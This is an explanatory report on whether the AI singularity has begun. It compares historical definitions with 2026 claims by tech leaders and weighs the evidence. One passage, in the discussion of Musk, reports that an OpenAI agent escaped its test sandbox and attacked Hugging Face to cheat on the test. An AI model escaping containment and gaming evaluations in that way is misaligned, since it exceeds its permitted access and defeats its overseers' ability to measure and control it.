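# Has the AI singularity begun? The claim Fortune reported in November 2026 and the evidence for it

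## What Fortune reported and what "singularity" means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point after which artificial intelligence (AI) drives change too fast for people to follow or predict. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s and placed the event in the future. In 2026 several heads of large technology companies began to say it had started. Fortune collected their statements in Jeremy Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026), which it published on 21 November as part of a package for its December/January issue.

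Kahn, who edits the magazine's AI coverage, opens with Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, who told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. He also cites four others. Elon Musk said much the same in January, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed in July. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in October that the singularity had begun. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke only of its "foothills". Kahn loosely defines the singularity as the point at which AI "drives technological change faster than humans can keep up".

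His evidence comes from business, mathematics and cybersecurity. Stripe reports a surge of new companies since January and faster growth among them, and the Nasdaq Economic Institute finds a rise in one-person firms in census data. In October OpenAI posted 722 mathematical papers produced by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems. Some mathematicians grieved, and others pointed out that people would need months or years to work through the proofs. In *Import AI 477*, the newsletter where he printed his IMF speech, Clark (2026) explains that the same gains that made AI good at writing software also made it good at attacking and defending computers.

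These facts bear on the claim in different ways. An economist could date and measure a jump in company formation, but Estrada (2026) cautions in *AI is moving fast. Can companies keep up?*, Fortune's follow-up for finance chiefs, that Stripe's figures do not establish how much of the improvement AI caused. The mathematics is closer to the runaway progress that the inventors of the singularity idea had in mind. Skill at breaking into computers is a new and dangerous capability, but linking it to a singularity requires a further argument.

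Kahn concedes that what the singularity is, and whether the world is in it, "may be a matter of interpretation". This is a large concession, because an exceptional year for science and start-ups might meet one definition, while another would require a machine that outthinks everybody. He still treats the acceleration itself, and AI's part in it, as beyond debate, which is more certainty than Estrada's caution about the business figures supports.

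In a companion piece, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), six people discuss whether developers can align AI (make it act on human values), whether people should merge their brains with it, and whether it will become conscious. Altman wonders whose values it should follow. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects many researchers to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, denies that they feel anything. This report doesn't need to resolve that disagreement, because a machine could speed up science or design its own successor without any inner experience.

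### The systems behind the claims

Most of the claims concern language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next fragment. It writes by picking a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Developers train this text predictor further on answers that people or automatic checks have scored, which turns it into a system that follows instructions, writes software and works through proofs.

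A model computes its output from its input using its weights, a very large set of numbers. The developer starts with random weights, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's results. This process is called a training run, and for a leading model it occupies a large data centre for weeks or months. Afterwards, the weights normally stay the same until the developer trains the model again, however long the model is used. The model can still take notes and consult them later.

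An agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools in a loop. Software gives the model a goal, and the model writes an action, such as a search or a command to run a program. The software performs the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. A company can run thousands of agents at once from a single set of weights.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems repeatedly build more capable successors with little human guidance. A model's weights do not change as it works, so the improvement has to come from new training runs. Agents devise a better training method, write the code, run the experiments and train a successor, which then does the same job better. An AI company whose engineers write code faster with a model's help has taken a step in that direction, but it has not yet achieved recursive self-improvement, because people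 still choose the problems and judge the results.

### Where the word comes from

The oldest of the texts is *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of Ulam's friend and fellow mathematician. One sentence describes a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live. Ulam writes that these give the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. He claims only that such a point appears to be approaching, and the sentence doesn't mention thinking machines. Just before it, he reports von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science, so the context is the fate of a civilisation.

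Both men would have known the word from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, if t is time in years, 1/(10 − t) equals 1 at t = 9, 10 at t = 9.9, and 100 at t = 9.99, but it has no value at t = 10. Exponential growth, however fast, has no singularity in this sense. A quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous, but it has a finite value on every date, and the same rule still gives the next year's value.

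The British statistician I. J. Good added machines to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

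Because Good's definition includes the word "all", a system that outdoes every mathematician at proofs but cannot run a laboratory does not meet it. His step from "could design a better machine" to "explosion" also assumes, without defending it, that each improvement does not make the next so much harder that the process stalls. The closest he comes to a defence is a guess that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He also described a period before the explosion in which people and machines working very closely together would perform the best intellectual feats. A mathematician steering a model towards a proof fits that description.

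Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, popularized the term "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) attributes the change to the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He lists several ways this might happen: computers might "wake up", networks might do so together with their users, people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the brain. He argues that once such entities drive progress, it will speed up and include the creation of even more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale".

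That phrase brings back the mathematical meaning. Suppose the first generation of machines needs two years to design the second, the second needs one year to design the third, and each later generation needs half as long as the one before. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, so on paper infinitely many generations fit before a fixed date. Real machines would run into limits of energy, materials and experiment long before that, but an observer could in principle tell shrinking intervals from steady ones.

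Vinge thought von Neumann was still talking about normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Hundreds of proofs that mathematicians have had no time to digest look a good deal like that glut, which is a problem for Kahn's looser definition. Whether they are more than that depends on whether the model that produced them counts as a greater-than-human intelligence or as a tool that is superhuman at some things.

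His essay also lists symptoms to expect beforehand: machines taking over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster. He wrote that the singularity itself would probably surprise even the researchers who set it off. His later notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) allow for a slower transition. They contrast a hard takeoff, which is very short, with a soft one that takes years and whose exact beginning and end may be "a matter of debate". If the takeoff is soft, people in its first year could reasonably disagree about whether it had started.

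The futurist Ray Kurzweil adopted the word for his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In its first chapter, which The Kurzweil Library reproduces, he describes a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it permanently transforms human life. He argues that information technology improves exponentially and at a predictable rate. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes a passage in which he concludes that the twenty-first century will bring some twenty thousand years' worth of progress. Kurzweil places the present near the "knee" of the curve, where a nearly flat line turns nearly vertical, but an exponential curve has no such point. It doubles at regular intervals along its whole length, and the apparent bend moves with the graph's scale, so no measurement could show that the world had reached it.

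The other half of Kurzweil's account, the merging of people with their machines, can be observed. In his article *Reinventing humanity* he predicts a "merger of man and machine", and he told the magazine ACM Ubiquity that merging would multiply the intelligence of civilisation by billions and ultimately trillions. Vinge had already given a section of his essay to amplifying human intelligence through computers, which he thought very likely an easier route than pure AI, although Kahn presents the idea as Kurzweil's addition. Kurzweil differs from Vinge in treating merging as a core feature of the event rather than one route among several. In the Fortune companion piece he describes it more loosely still, saying that putting language and purpose into a machine is already "a way of us expanding who we are". If that counts as merging, anyone who uses a chatbot has begun to merge. On the same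 page, the philosopher Susan Schneider discusses literal brain enhancement and warns that after too many changes the person who remains may not be you.

By the time generative AI made the word fashionable again, it had all of these meanings. Axios' *The singularity is here, again* (2023) reported that believers mostly meant self-improving AI more powerful than humankind. Some expected human extinction, and others expected people to merge with machines. The looser claim now in circulation is that change has become too fast for people to keep up with, and it doesn't require a superhuman mind. It also doesn't specify who must fall behind, or at what. Ulam records that von Neumann, in one of his last articles, regretted that no single brain could have more than a passing knowledge of a third of pure mathematics. By that standard, people had already stopped keeping up in the 1950s, and AI was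 not the cause. The loose claim is new only if the pace has changed markedly, AI is the cause, and the people falling behind include those whose job is to check, use or govern the results.

| Meaning | What it asserts | What would have to be observed |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's remark, in Ulam | Technology brings human history to a point beyond which life cannot go on in its known form | Basic institutions such as paid work, schooling or the state stop functioning in a recognisable way, and technology is the cause |
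| Intelligence explosion, in Good | A machine better than people at every intellectual task designs a better one, and so on | One system that beats the best human experts across the board, machine design included, followed by successors that machines designed and that improve on it each time |
| Superhuman intelligence, in Vinge | Minds greater than human drive progress and create still greater minds | A greater-than-human intelligence, in a machine or an enhanced person, that leads research; shorter and shorter gaps between generations; forecasts from past trends that fail badly |
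| Merger, in Kurzweil | Human and machine intelligence combine, and most "human" intelligence becomes non-biological | Large numbers of people who do much of their own thinking on hardware joined to their brains, with abilities far outside the old human range |
| The loose meaning, in Kahn | AI drives change faster than people can keep up | Science and technology moving well above their earlier pace because of AI, while experts, firms and governments fall further behind in checking and absorbing the results |
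| A bend in the trend, in Stripe's letter | Long-term trends have reached a major inflection point | Measures such as business creation or productivity that leave their old path and stay off it, with AI as the main cause |

The strict meanings mostly imply the loose one. An intelligence explosion would certainly exceed human understanding. The reverse is not true, because AI could double the speed of science for a decade and then level off without any machine ever designing a better machine unaided. The other meanings also don't imply humans merging with machines, since Good's machines could surpass people whose brains remained unchanged.

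### What the quoted leaders are claiming

The Collisons make the most modest claim of the group. Primack and Lawler (2026), in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, published the letter on the news site Axios and reported that Stripe used the phrase to mean a major inflection point in long-term trends, the sense in the table's last row. The founders called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Their claim does not require a machine smarter than people, and a few more years of business data could confirm or refute it.

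Musk and Altman make bolder claims and define their terms less. The business writer Bernard Marr quotes Altman as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity," and Musk has said that "we have entered the singularity." Neither statement comes with a test. Kahn adds that both men have talked of humans eventually having to merge with computers, as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. They therefore seem to place the merger in the future, so they cannot mean that Kurzweil's singularity is complete. Marr advises some caution with such statements from people who build and sell AI, because their companies depend on persuading investors and customers that it will transform the world.

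Hassabis's remark about the foothills implies that the singularity is near but has not yet arrived.

Clark gives the fullest statement, and it shows how easily the meanings of "singularity" can be confused. He told the IMF that researchers and science-fiction authors had long forecast AI systems that would speed up scientific and technical progress until people found it hard to keep pace. He said that "they call this the singularity" and that 2026 had brought convincing evidence of its beginning. Kahn reports that Clark quoted Vinge for this loose definition, but the wording is Clark's own. The Vinge passage he quoted next starts from the condition that "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress".

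Clark's examples support the loose claim much better than they support Vinge's. They include AI systems that propose solutions to old mathematical problems, help biologists design viruses and drug candidates, and operate laboratory equipment. These examples are relevant to the pace of research, but none shows an intelligence that surpasses people in general. Clark writes "The singularity is here," but his wording is often more careful. Within a few lines of that sentence, he speaks of "first signs" that AI may be capable of science at the frontier and says that AI is "contributing to its own development", which is a much weaker claim than recursive self-improvement.

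He could answer that the speed-up is how the strict singularity starts, which Vinge's soft takeoff would allow. In that case, "it has begun" is partly a forecast that the present acceleration will continue until it produces superhuman minds. Evidence about 2026 alone can settle only whether the acceleration is happening now.

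## The case that it has begun

The leaders who think the singularity has begun disagree about when. Sam Altman described it as under way in June 2025, Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison chose 1 January 2026, and Jack Clark says convincing evidence arrived during 2026. To support the claim, Elon Musk points to what machines can do, Altman to how people get used to it, the Collisons to business statistics and Clark to science. Only Clark argues for it at length.

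### Musk's posts and Altman's gentle singularity

Elon Musk had been making the claim since January, and he repeated it on X in late July 2026. He was replying to a post about recent advances in AI, including a security breach that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. OpenAI was testing an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, when the agent broke out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on the test. In *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Axios quotes Musk giving a reason for his claim: "AI is already superhuman at many things."

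Musk's reason is true, but it was true of computers long before anyone said the singularity had begun. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, and a chess program beat the world champion in 1997. I. J. Good required superiority at all intellectual activities, so Musk's claim depends on how much "many things" covers. He does not specify this, or say whether it includes the abilities that matter most here, such as designing better AI.

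The breach supports his case less than it may seem to. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity AI would escape human control, set its own goals and sustain itself. The OpenAI agent was pursuing a task people gave it, and the company was able to shut it down. Jackson's test is stricter than Vinge's in one respect, since a machine could be more intelligent than everyone and still do only what people ask. But even by Vinge's standard, the breach is evidence that the agent was skilled at hacking and that its enclosure was weak, and a system can have that skill without being more intelligent than people in general.

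In a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", Altman argued that the transformation would come gradually, as one improvement in AI after another became routine, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary. 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *Stripe 拒絕 IPO 策略*, adds that Altman thought it had already started and could not be reversed. He was more emphatic on the podcast *Relentless*, released on the weekend of 25 July 2026: "This is the moment." He recalled that a decade earlier he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it themselves, and said he had now begun to think about what comes after it. Altman's expectations have changed and may be well informed, but he offered no measurement to support them.

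The podcast and the essay are in some tension, because a change that unfolds gradually has no single moment. The essay's account, which resembles Vinge's soft takeoff, is more useful because it explains how people could be living through a singularity while still going to work as usual. Kurzweil had expected a much more conspicuous change, with human-level AI around 2029 and people merging with computers around 2045.

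Almost nothing could refute the gentle version. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that each new capability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Ordinary life also counts in its favour, because Altman predicts that life will feel ordinary. Perhaps only a long stall in AI's progress would contradict him.

Altman's view also fits awkwardly with the loose meaning of "singularity", because people who absorb every advance as routine are, in one sense, keeping up. He could reasonably reply that getting used to a technology is different from understanding or governing it, and that a person may find it normal for a machine to prove theorems without being able to check the proofs. But then the calm of daily life isn't evidence either way, and the evidence would have to come from the people whose job is to check and govern the technology.

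### Stripe's letter to its investors

Patrick and John Collison gave their date in a letter of 19 August 2026, which Primack and Lawler obtained. They wrote it on the purchase of OpenRouter, whose software passes developers' requests to any of the major AI models. The letter (Stripe, 2026) is mostly about products and results, but a few lines cover the singularity, including the statement that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Kahn quotes them as announcing that the world "had entered the singularity", which sounds as if they had discovered this rather than decided it.

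It is sensible for Stripe to operate as if the singularity had begun, even though nobody has confirmed it, because the company has to decide now which products to build for its customers' needs in two years. If the founders plan for a lasting change that never comes, they will have built some tools too early, but if they plan for business as usual and the change is real, they may lose the market to a faster competitor. These risks explain Stripe's decision, but they aren't evidence that the singularity has begun.

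The founders distance themselves from "millenarian forecasts" and give the rate at which people start companies as an example of the inflection they have in mind. Immediately afterwards, they call it a "phase change". Statisticians can look for a bend in a trend, but a phase change, like water turning to ice, implies that the economy now works by different rules. The founders' figures could establish that the trend has bent, but the claim that the rules have changed is an interpretation of that bend.

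Patrick Collison had suggested the idea more cautiously six months earlier. *Stripe Collison brothers reveal 34% growth, tender offer* (TBPN Digest, 2026) summarises an interview of 24 February in which he speculated that people might look back on the first quarter of 2026 as the first quarter of the singularity. He admitted that this could seem completely delusional in hindsight. He also described a phase transition in 2025, when new businesses on Stripe became more numerous and more successful, and said that early signs from 2026 pointed to a further acceleration. If the trends had already turned in 2025, 1 January 2026 is only an approximate date for a change that was already under way. This does little to weaken the claim, since economic trends seldom turn on a particular day.

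The Collisons mostly expect the singularity to bring more business. They invite investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about ten times today's. If output per person everywhere matched Ireland's, at around $100,000 a year, the world would be 80% of the way there. They want AI to enhance "human agency" and hope it will help small companies compete with large ones, though they add that "nothing is foreordained". If the whole world became as rich as Ireland and people still founded and ran the companies, the economy would have changed enormously but would still be recognisable.

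One point in the letter is close to Vinge's view that the singularity would force people to discard their old models of the world. The Collisons write that the world is becoming harder to predict and that wise people's forecasts have already failed badly. But such forecasts fail in ordinary times too. The failures would count as evidence only if they were more frequent or larger than they used to be, and the Collisons don't make that comparison.

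### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Jack Clark wrote on 19 October 2026 that the world was in the "early stages" of the singularity. Clark was a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI in 2016 and later helped to found Anthropic. He made the claim when he posted the text of his Per Jacobsson lecture, which he had given two days earlier in Bangkok during the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. He spoke to several hundred government and finance officials, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社, in *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026). In the post, he described himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people bringing it about. He has since repeated the claim in *Import AI 482*, which mentions "the singularity which has already begun" as an inspiration for one of his short stories.

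Clark uses "singularity" in its loose sense, and he repeated that definition to the editor of the IMF's magazine, as Bhatt reports in *Bangkok*. 财联社 defined it more alarmingly as AI development outrunning human control. But it also reports him saying that AI remains under human control for now and that only a few years are left to build safeguards, so his claim is about the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers to speak of "the AI exponential", as Axios notes. In the mathematical sense, an exponential is a weaker claim than a singularity.

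Clark did not number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. For half a century research productivity has been falling in most countries, which have had to employ more and more researchers.
2. AI systems can now extend human labour, including research, and automate parts of it.
3. Software development changed first, and AI systems now outperform most software engineers.
4. The same underlying models now work at the frontier of several sciences.
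5. Developers can copy an AI system's expertise at once, while a human expert takes decades to train.
6. So the pace of science as a whole will increase in the coming years.
7. Such an increase is what people mean by the singularity, and it has begun.

A field's pace is the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, meaning the progress each one makes. If productivity halves, the field needs twice as many researchers to keep the same pace. Clark thinks it takes 10 or 15 years of education and millions of dollars to produce a small group of new specialists. He sees AI as an appealing way to enlarge the research workforce without that wait.

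The same premise also limits what Clark can conclude. AI adds research effort, but it does not make the remaining ideas any easier to find, and the easy ones run out sooner. If AI multiplied research effort by ten and each unit of effort then yielded a fifth of what it did before, science would move only twice as fast. That would still be extraordinary, and progress per human scientist would rise even though progress per unit of effort had fallen. Only measurement can settle how much the extra effort speeds up science, and he does not estimate it.

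He expects science and robotics to follow the same course as software. He told Bhatt that AI systems slowly became better at coding and then, in about 2024, spread very rapidly through the profession. He said in the lecture that researchers at Anthropic now produce far more code than in the company's early years.

Software was an unusually easy place to start, however. A programmer can run a program and often see within seconds whether it works. A failed attempt wastes almost nothing, and an agent can carry out every step on a computer. Mathematics has most of these advantages, because a computer can check a formal proof, and it is the science in which AI has advanced furthest, solving famous problems such as Navier–Stokes. Biology and materials science have few of them, because their experiments often involve slow physical processes, such as growing cells. The success in mathematics therefore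 confirms that AI's progress was not confined to software, but it is weaker evidence about fields that depend on such experiments.

Clark's best reason for expecting the pattern to spread is that one model does all this work. A better general model can help programmers, chemists and physicists on the day it comes out, whereas a better chess computer did nothing for drug design. He cites test scores to show how broad the improvement is. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, rose from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7% in the week of the lecture. On FrontierMath, a collection of problems curated by professional mathematicians, it rose from 2% in November 2024 to 94%.

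Those comparisons need care. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) reports that the 67.7% is for a model using tools. The 94% is for a revised version of FrontierMath and covers 295 problems in its first three tiers, excluding 43 in a fourth. The rise is far too large for these details to explain, but it shows improvement only on tests.

TheoPhysEval, a theoretical physics test that Clark described at more length, gets closer to expert work. Physicists around the world supplied 50 unpublished problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties. When the organisers investigated its apparent mistakes, the model maintained that it was right, and in several cases the experts rechecked their calculations and found subtle errors. The final score was 49 out of 50. The model cannot simply have memorised the experts' answers, because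 some of those answers were wrong. Still, a physicist had chosen each problem and knew that it could be solved, and finding such problems is a large part of research. TheoPhysEval cautions, as EconoTimes reports, that AI agents have yet to lead new advances in theoretical physics.

Since the lecture, Clark has reported a test that covers more of a scientist's job. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked agents to measure how an unknown material conducts and stores heat. Each agent received data from one experiment and designed up to four more. It also used a simulator that was sometimes physically wrong, without knowing whether it was. When the simulator lacked some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their standard settings. Written exams don't require an agent to design experiments and question its simulator. However,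 the researchers chose the problem and had the exact answer to check the results against.

Clark connects "AI can do science" to "science will speed up" with a claim about creativity. He argues that extending the frontier of knowledge requires creativity, so a system that succeeds at it should be able to solve problems creatively in many other domains. One of those is AI research, where he thinks the effect on innovation could be explosive. This part of his argument is the closest to Good's intelligence explosion.

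It is a generalisation from the fields where AI has done best, and Clark's newsletter contains a counterexample. Shortly before the lecture he covered Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of what people infer from a picture or video clip, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People scored 93.1 and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6. Clark was impressed that a language model did so well at something many people had thought would need a different kind of system. He may be right to be impressed, but a model that can correct physicists still did much worse than people on this test, so ability in one domain does not guarantee ability in another.

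### A billion virtual scientists

Clark began the lecture by saying that he is one human being who needed almost 40 years to become able to give it. Later he asked the officials what it would mean to run thousands of copies of him, each available immediately. This is possible with an AI system, given enough computing capacity. Good's argument needed machines cleverer than people, but Clark's would work with machines only as clever as a capable scientist, because the number of experts could grow as fast as companies install computers. That makes Clark's the stronger argument for faster science, but it does not lead to Good's result, since many able researchers may speed up progress without ever amounting to a greater-than-human mind.

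UNESCO estimates that the world has about ten million scientists. Clark imagines them directing a billion virtual ones, or even ten billion. With a billion, each human scientist would have a hundred to supervise and could give each one 24 minutes in a 40-hour week spent on nothing else. With ten billion, each would get less than two and a half minutes. Clark concedes that the world has too few human scientists to oversee the work. He calls the virtual colleagues "like-minded experts", which points to another weakness. Human scientists catch one another's errors partly because they have had different teachers and careers. Copies of one system are likely to share its blind spots, so a thousand that agree may provide little more assurance than one.

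Laboratories are also in short supply. Clark told the officials that having many proposed drugs is of little use if only a few can ever be tested. If a drug takes two years to discover and eight years to test, instantaneous discovery by AI would still leave patients waiting eight years instead of ten. In a later issue of his newsletter, Clark presented a start-up named Petrichor as a symptom of the singularity. Petrichor is building a biology laboratory where AI systems can order experiments without a person in between. It promises results "as quickly as the biology allows", so the speed of biological processes would still be a limit.

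His remedy is for governments to invest in laboratories, robots and scientific equipment, and to find quicker routes from the laboratory to the clinic, the factory and the field. Poorer countries could supply raw materials and set up their own testing facilities. This is practical advice, but it makes his conclusion conditional. If science as a whole speeds up only where governments and companies expand their capacity, then the acceleration in much of science depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

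### Whether the conclusion follows

Clark's premises give good grounds for expecting faster science, above all in fields whose work is done on computers, because he can point to capable systems and a reason to think people will use them. They are weaker support for the claim that the singularity has begun. To show that science has already sped up, he would need a count of results, such as useful materials or successful drugs, that has risen above its earlier trend. He mostly gives examples instead, which don't show whether the rate of discovery has changed. A hundred AI-assisted discoveries in a year are an acceleration only if they add to the number people would have made anyway.

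He also mentions Anthropic's scenario for the American economy in 2030, but it cannot supply the missing evidence because it assumes that models can do a broad range of tasks without help and spread quickly.

The claim that the singularity has begun is easier to defend in mathematics. Clark told the officials that people were now spending time trying to decode what AI systems had found. He later wrote that people might need tens or hundreds of times as long to understand the systems' papers as the systems had needed to produce them. Mathematics therefore fits the loose definition of the singularity, because AI drives the pace and the experts fall behind. That is enough to grant Clark's claim if "begun" means begun in at least one field, but showing that science in general is outrunning people would require similar evidence from a few sciences that depend on laboratories.

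Even in mathematics, it isn't clear what counts as progress. A proof that a computer has checked is correct whether or not anyone understands it, and a drug can cure patients before anyone knows how it works. But a new theory or method is of little use to other scientists until they understand it. Clark treats this as a choice for society and asks in which parts of science people want true understanding. Science is accelerating sharply in some areas if results count as soon as machines produce them, but less if they count only once people can build on them. The backlog that leads Clark to speak of a singularity is part of the reason for the difference.

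He could defend his choice of tense by comparing the singularity to an epidemic. Doctors can say that an epidemic has begun while the hospitals are still empty, provided they know that each patient infects more than one other person. The comparison is a good one, but the equivalent evidence for AI is missing. It would have to show that each advance makes the next one come sooner by enough to keep the process going. Clark's remark that AI contributes to its own development implies some feedback, but he does not say how strong it is.

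In the second half of the lecture, Clark discusses choices that he assumes people can still make. He calls for the strictest human oversight of AI in biology. He warns that companies such as his could lose control of AI research unless they move extremely carefully, and says governments will probably need to write rules. He wants developers to go "slowly and deliberately", and he thinks humanity has a handful of years to become wise enough. If people can still set the pace, change has not yet outpaced them. His advice does not depend on the singularity having begun, because a finance minister who accepted only the forecast would have the same reasons to build laboratories and write rules.

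By Clark's own timetable, Good's intelligence explosion has not started. In a lecture at Oxford earlier in the year, printed in *Import AI 458*, he was already asking how to come to terms with "living through the singularity". In the same lecture he predicted that people and an AI system would together make a Nobel-winning discovery in April 2027, and that AI systems would be able to design their own successors by December 2028. By October he had brought the second date forward because of a new test of how well models design and interpret experiments in AI development, on which the best model did better than experts from leading companies. He now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. When Axios surveyed the industry in the summer, people were still choosing the research goals, validating the results and overseeing the computers.

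## The case that it is near but not here

Demis Hassabis sees much the same progress as Altman and Clark, but he thinks the decisive event, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is still a few years away. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Anthropic's Dario Amodei take similar positions, although Amodei prefers a different word for what is happening.

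### Hassabis's foothills

Hassabis closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity". Kahn attributes the phrase to a Stanford podcast, but Hassabis spoke on the podcast later that week and was explaining what he had said on stage. McDowell (2026) published the transcript in June. Hassabis thinks that people will look back in about ten years and realise that they were standing in the foothills in 2026. He uses "singularity" to mean the era around the arrival of AGI, which he then expected in 2030, give or take a year.

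Hassabis had put it differently a few hours after the conference. *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes him as saying that "singularity" "means the era that we're in". On that wording the singularity has begun, and Hassabis agrees with Altman. His two statements are compatible if the era starts some years before AGI, but then "near" and "here" differ only in when the era is taken to begin. His other remarks suggest a later start. He told the Stanford audience that a lot more work remained, and Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quotes him describing the present stage as "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive.

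In January he thought AGI needed one or two more real breakthroughs, according to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026). It lists continual learning (lasting learning from experience while in use) and world models among the interview's subjects. A world model is an internal simulation that lets a system predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions. In May he told Albergotti that AGI would have to understand the physical world and would almost certainly need to plan in images as well as text.

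Hassabis has also proposed a test, described in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. OpenAI's mathematical papers addressed problems that people had already posed, whereas Einstein had to find a new way of thinking about gravity. Nearly every human physicist would fail this test. It would also be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, so a system might fail only because it had too little to read. A few modern sentences that slipped into the training text could also give the answer away.

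Early in 2026 he expected AGI in five to ten years at the earliest, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. By October he was telling the Wall Street Journal two to three years, and "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala cautions that news outlets disagree about the earlier forecasts, so the size of the shift is uncertain. AI may have surprised him repeatedly, which would be some evidence that the threshold is close. But a forecaster who expects to shorten his estimate again should shorten it now, so a steady drift in one direction also suggests that his earlier dates were too cautious, or that he is following the mood of his industry.

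He told Axios that his words at the conference were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare, and he described the coming year of agents as a practice run for AGI. At Stanford he predicted that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, over a decade instead of a century. That would be a hundred times as much change per year, too much to seem ordinary. Altman, by contrast, expects people to absorb the singularity as routine.

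### From chief executive to chairman

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the laboratory. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, gave AGI as a reason for the change. Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to influence what came next. Pichai cited the foothills remark in his own message.

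The same day, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left for a start-up that aims to automate AI research. Axios called the upheaval the clearest institutional evidence yet that AI's builders see something extraordinary approaching. Giving up control of a leading laboratory because of a belief shows more conviction than only stating it, but there are other explanations for the move. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next flagship model, was months past its June target. The company had also lost a co-leader of Gemini to OpenAI and a Nobel laureate to Anthropic, and *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) mentions mounting pressure from those two rivals. Five days after the announcement, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described a laboratory in trouble.

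Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. Hassabis's message partly supports this. He wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". If Hassabis gave up mainly a title, the move adds little to what he had already said in May.

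### Bostrom's event horizon

Nick Bostrom, who founded the former Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but he thinks current systems lack continual learning. He told Business Insider that using one is like working with a brilliant and well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports.

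He also compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon, not even light, can get back out. No visible surface marks the horizon, and a person falling through that of a very large black hole would feel nothing unusual. People might likewise pass a point of no return in AI's development without noticing.

The event horizon comparison by itself supports neither side. Altman said in 2025 that the world was past the event horizon, and Kahn (2025) thought he might be right. But if nobody can feel the crossing, neither Altman's sense of having crossed nor Hassabis's sense of not having crossed is evidence. According to *The event horizon is near*, a short blog post, the horizon always appears further down to someone who is falling in. People on either side of it could therefore say that it was near but not here.

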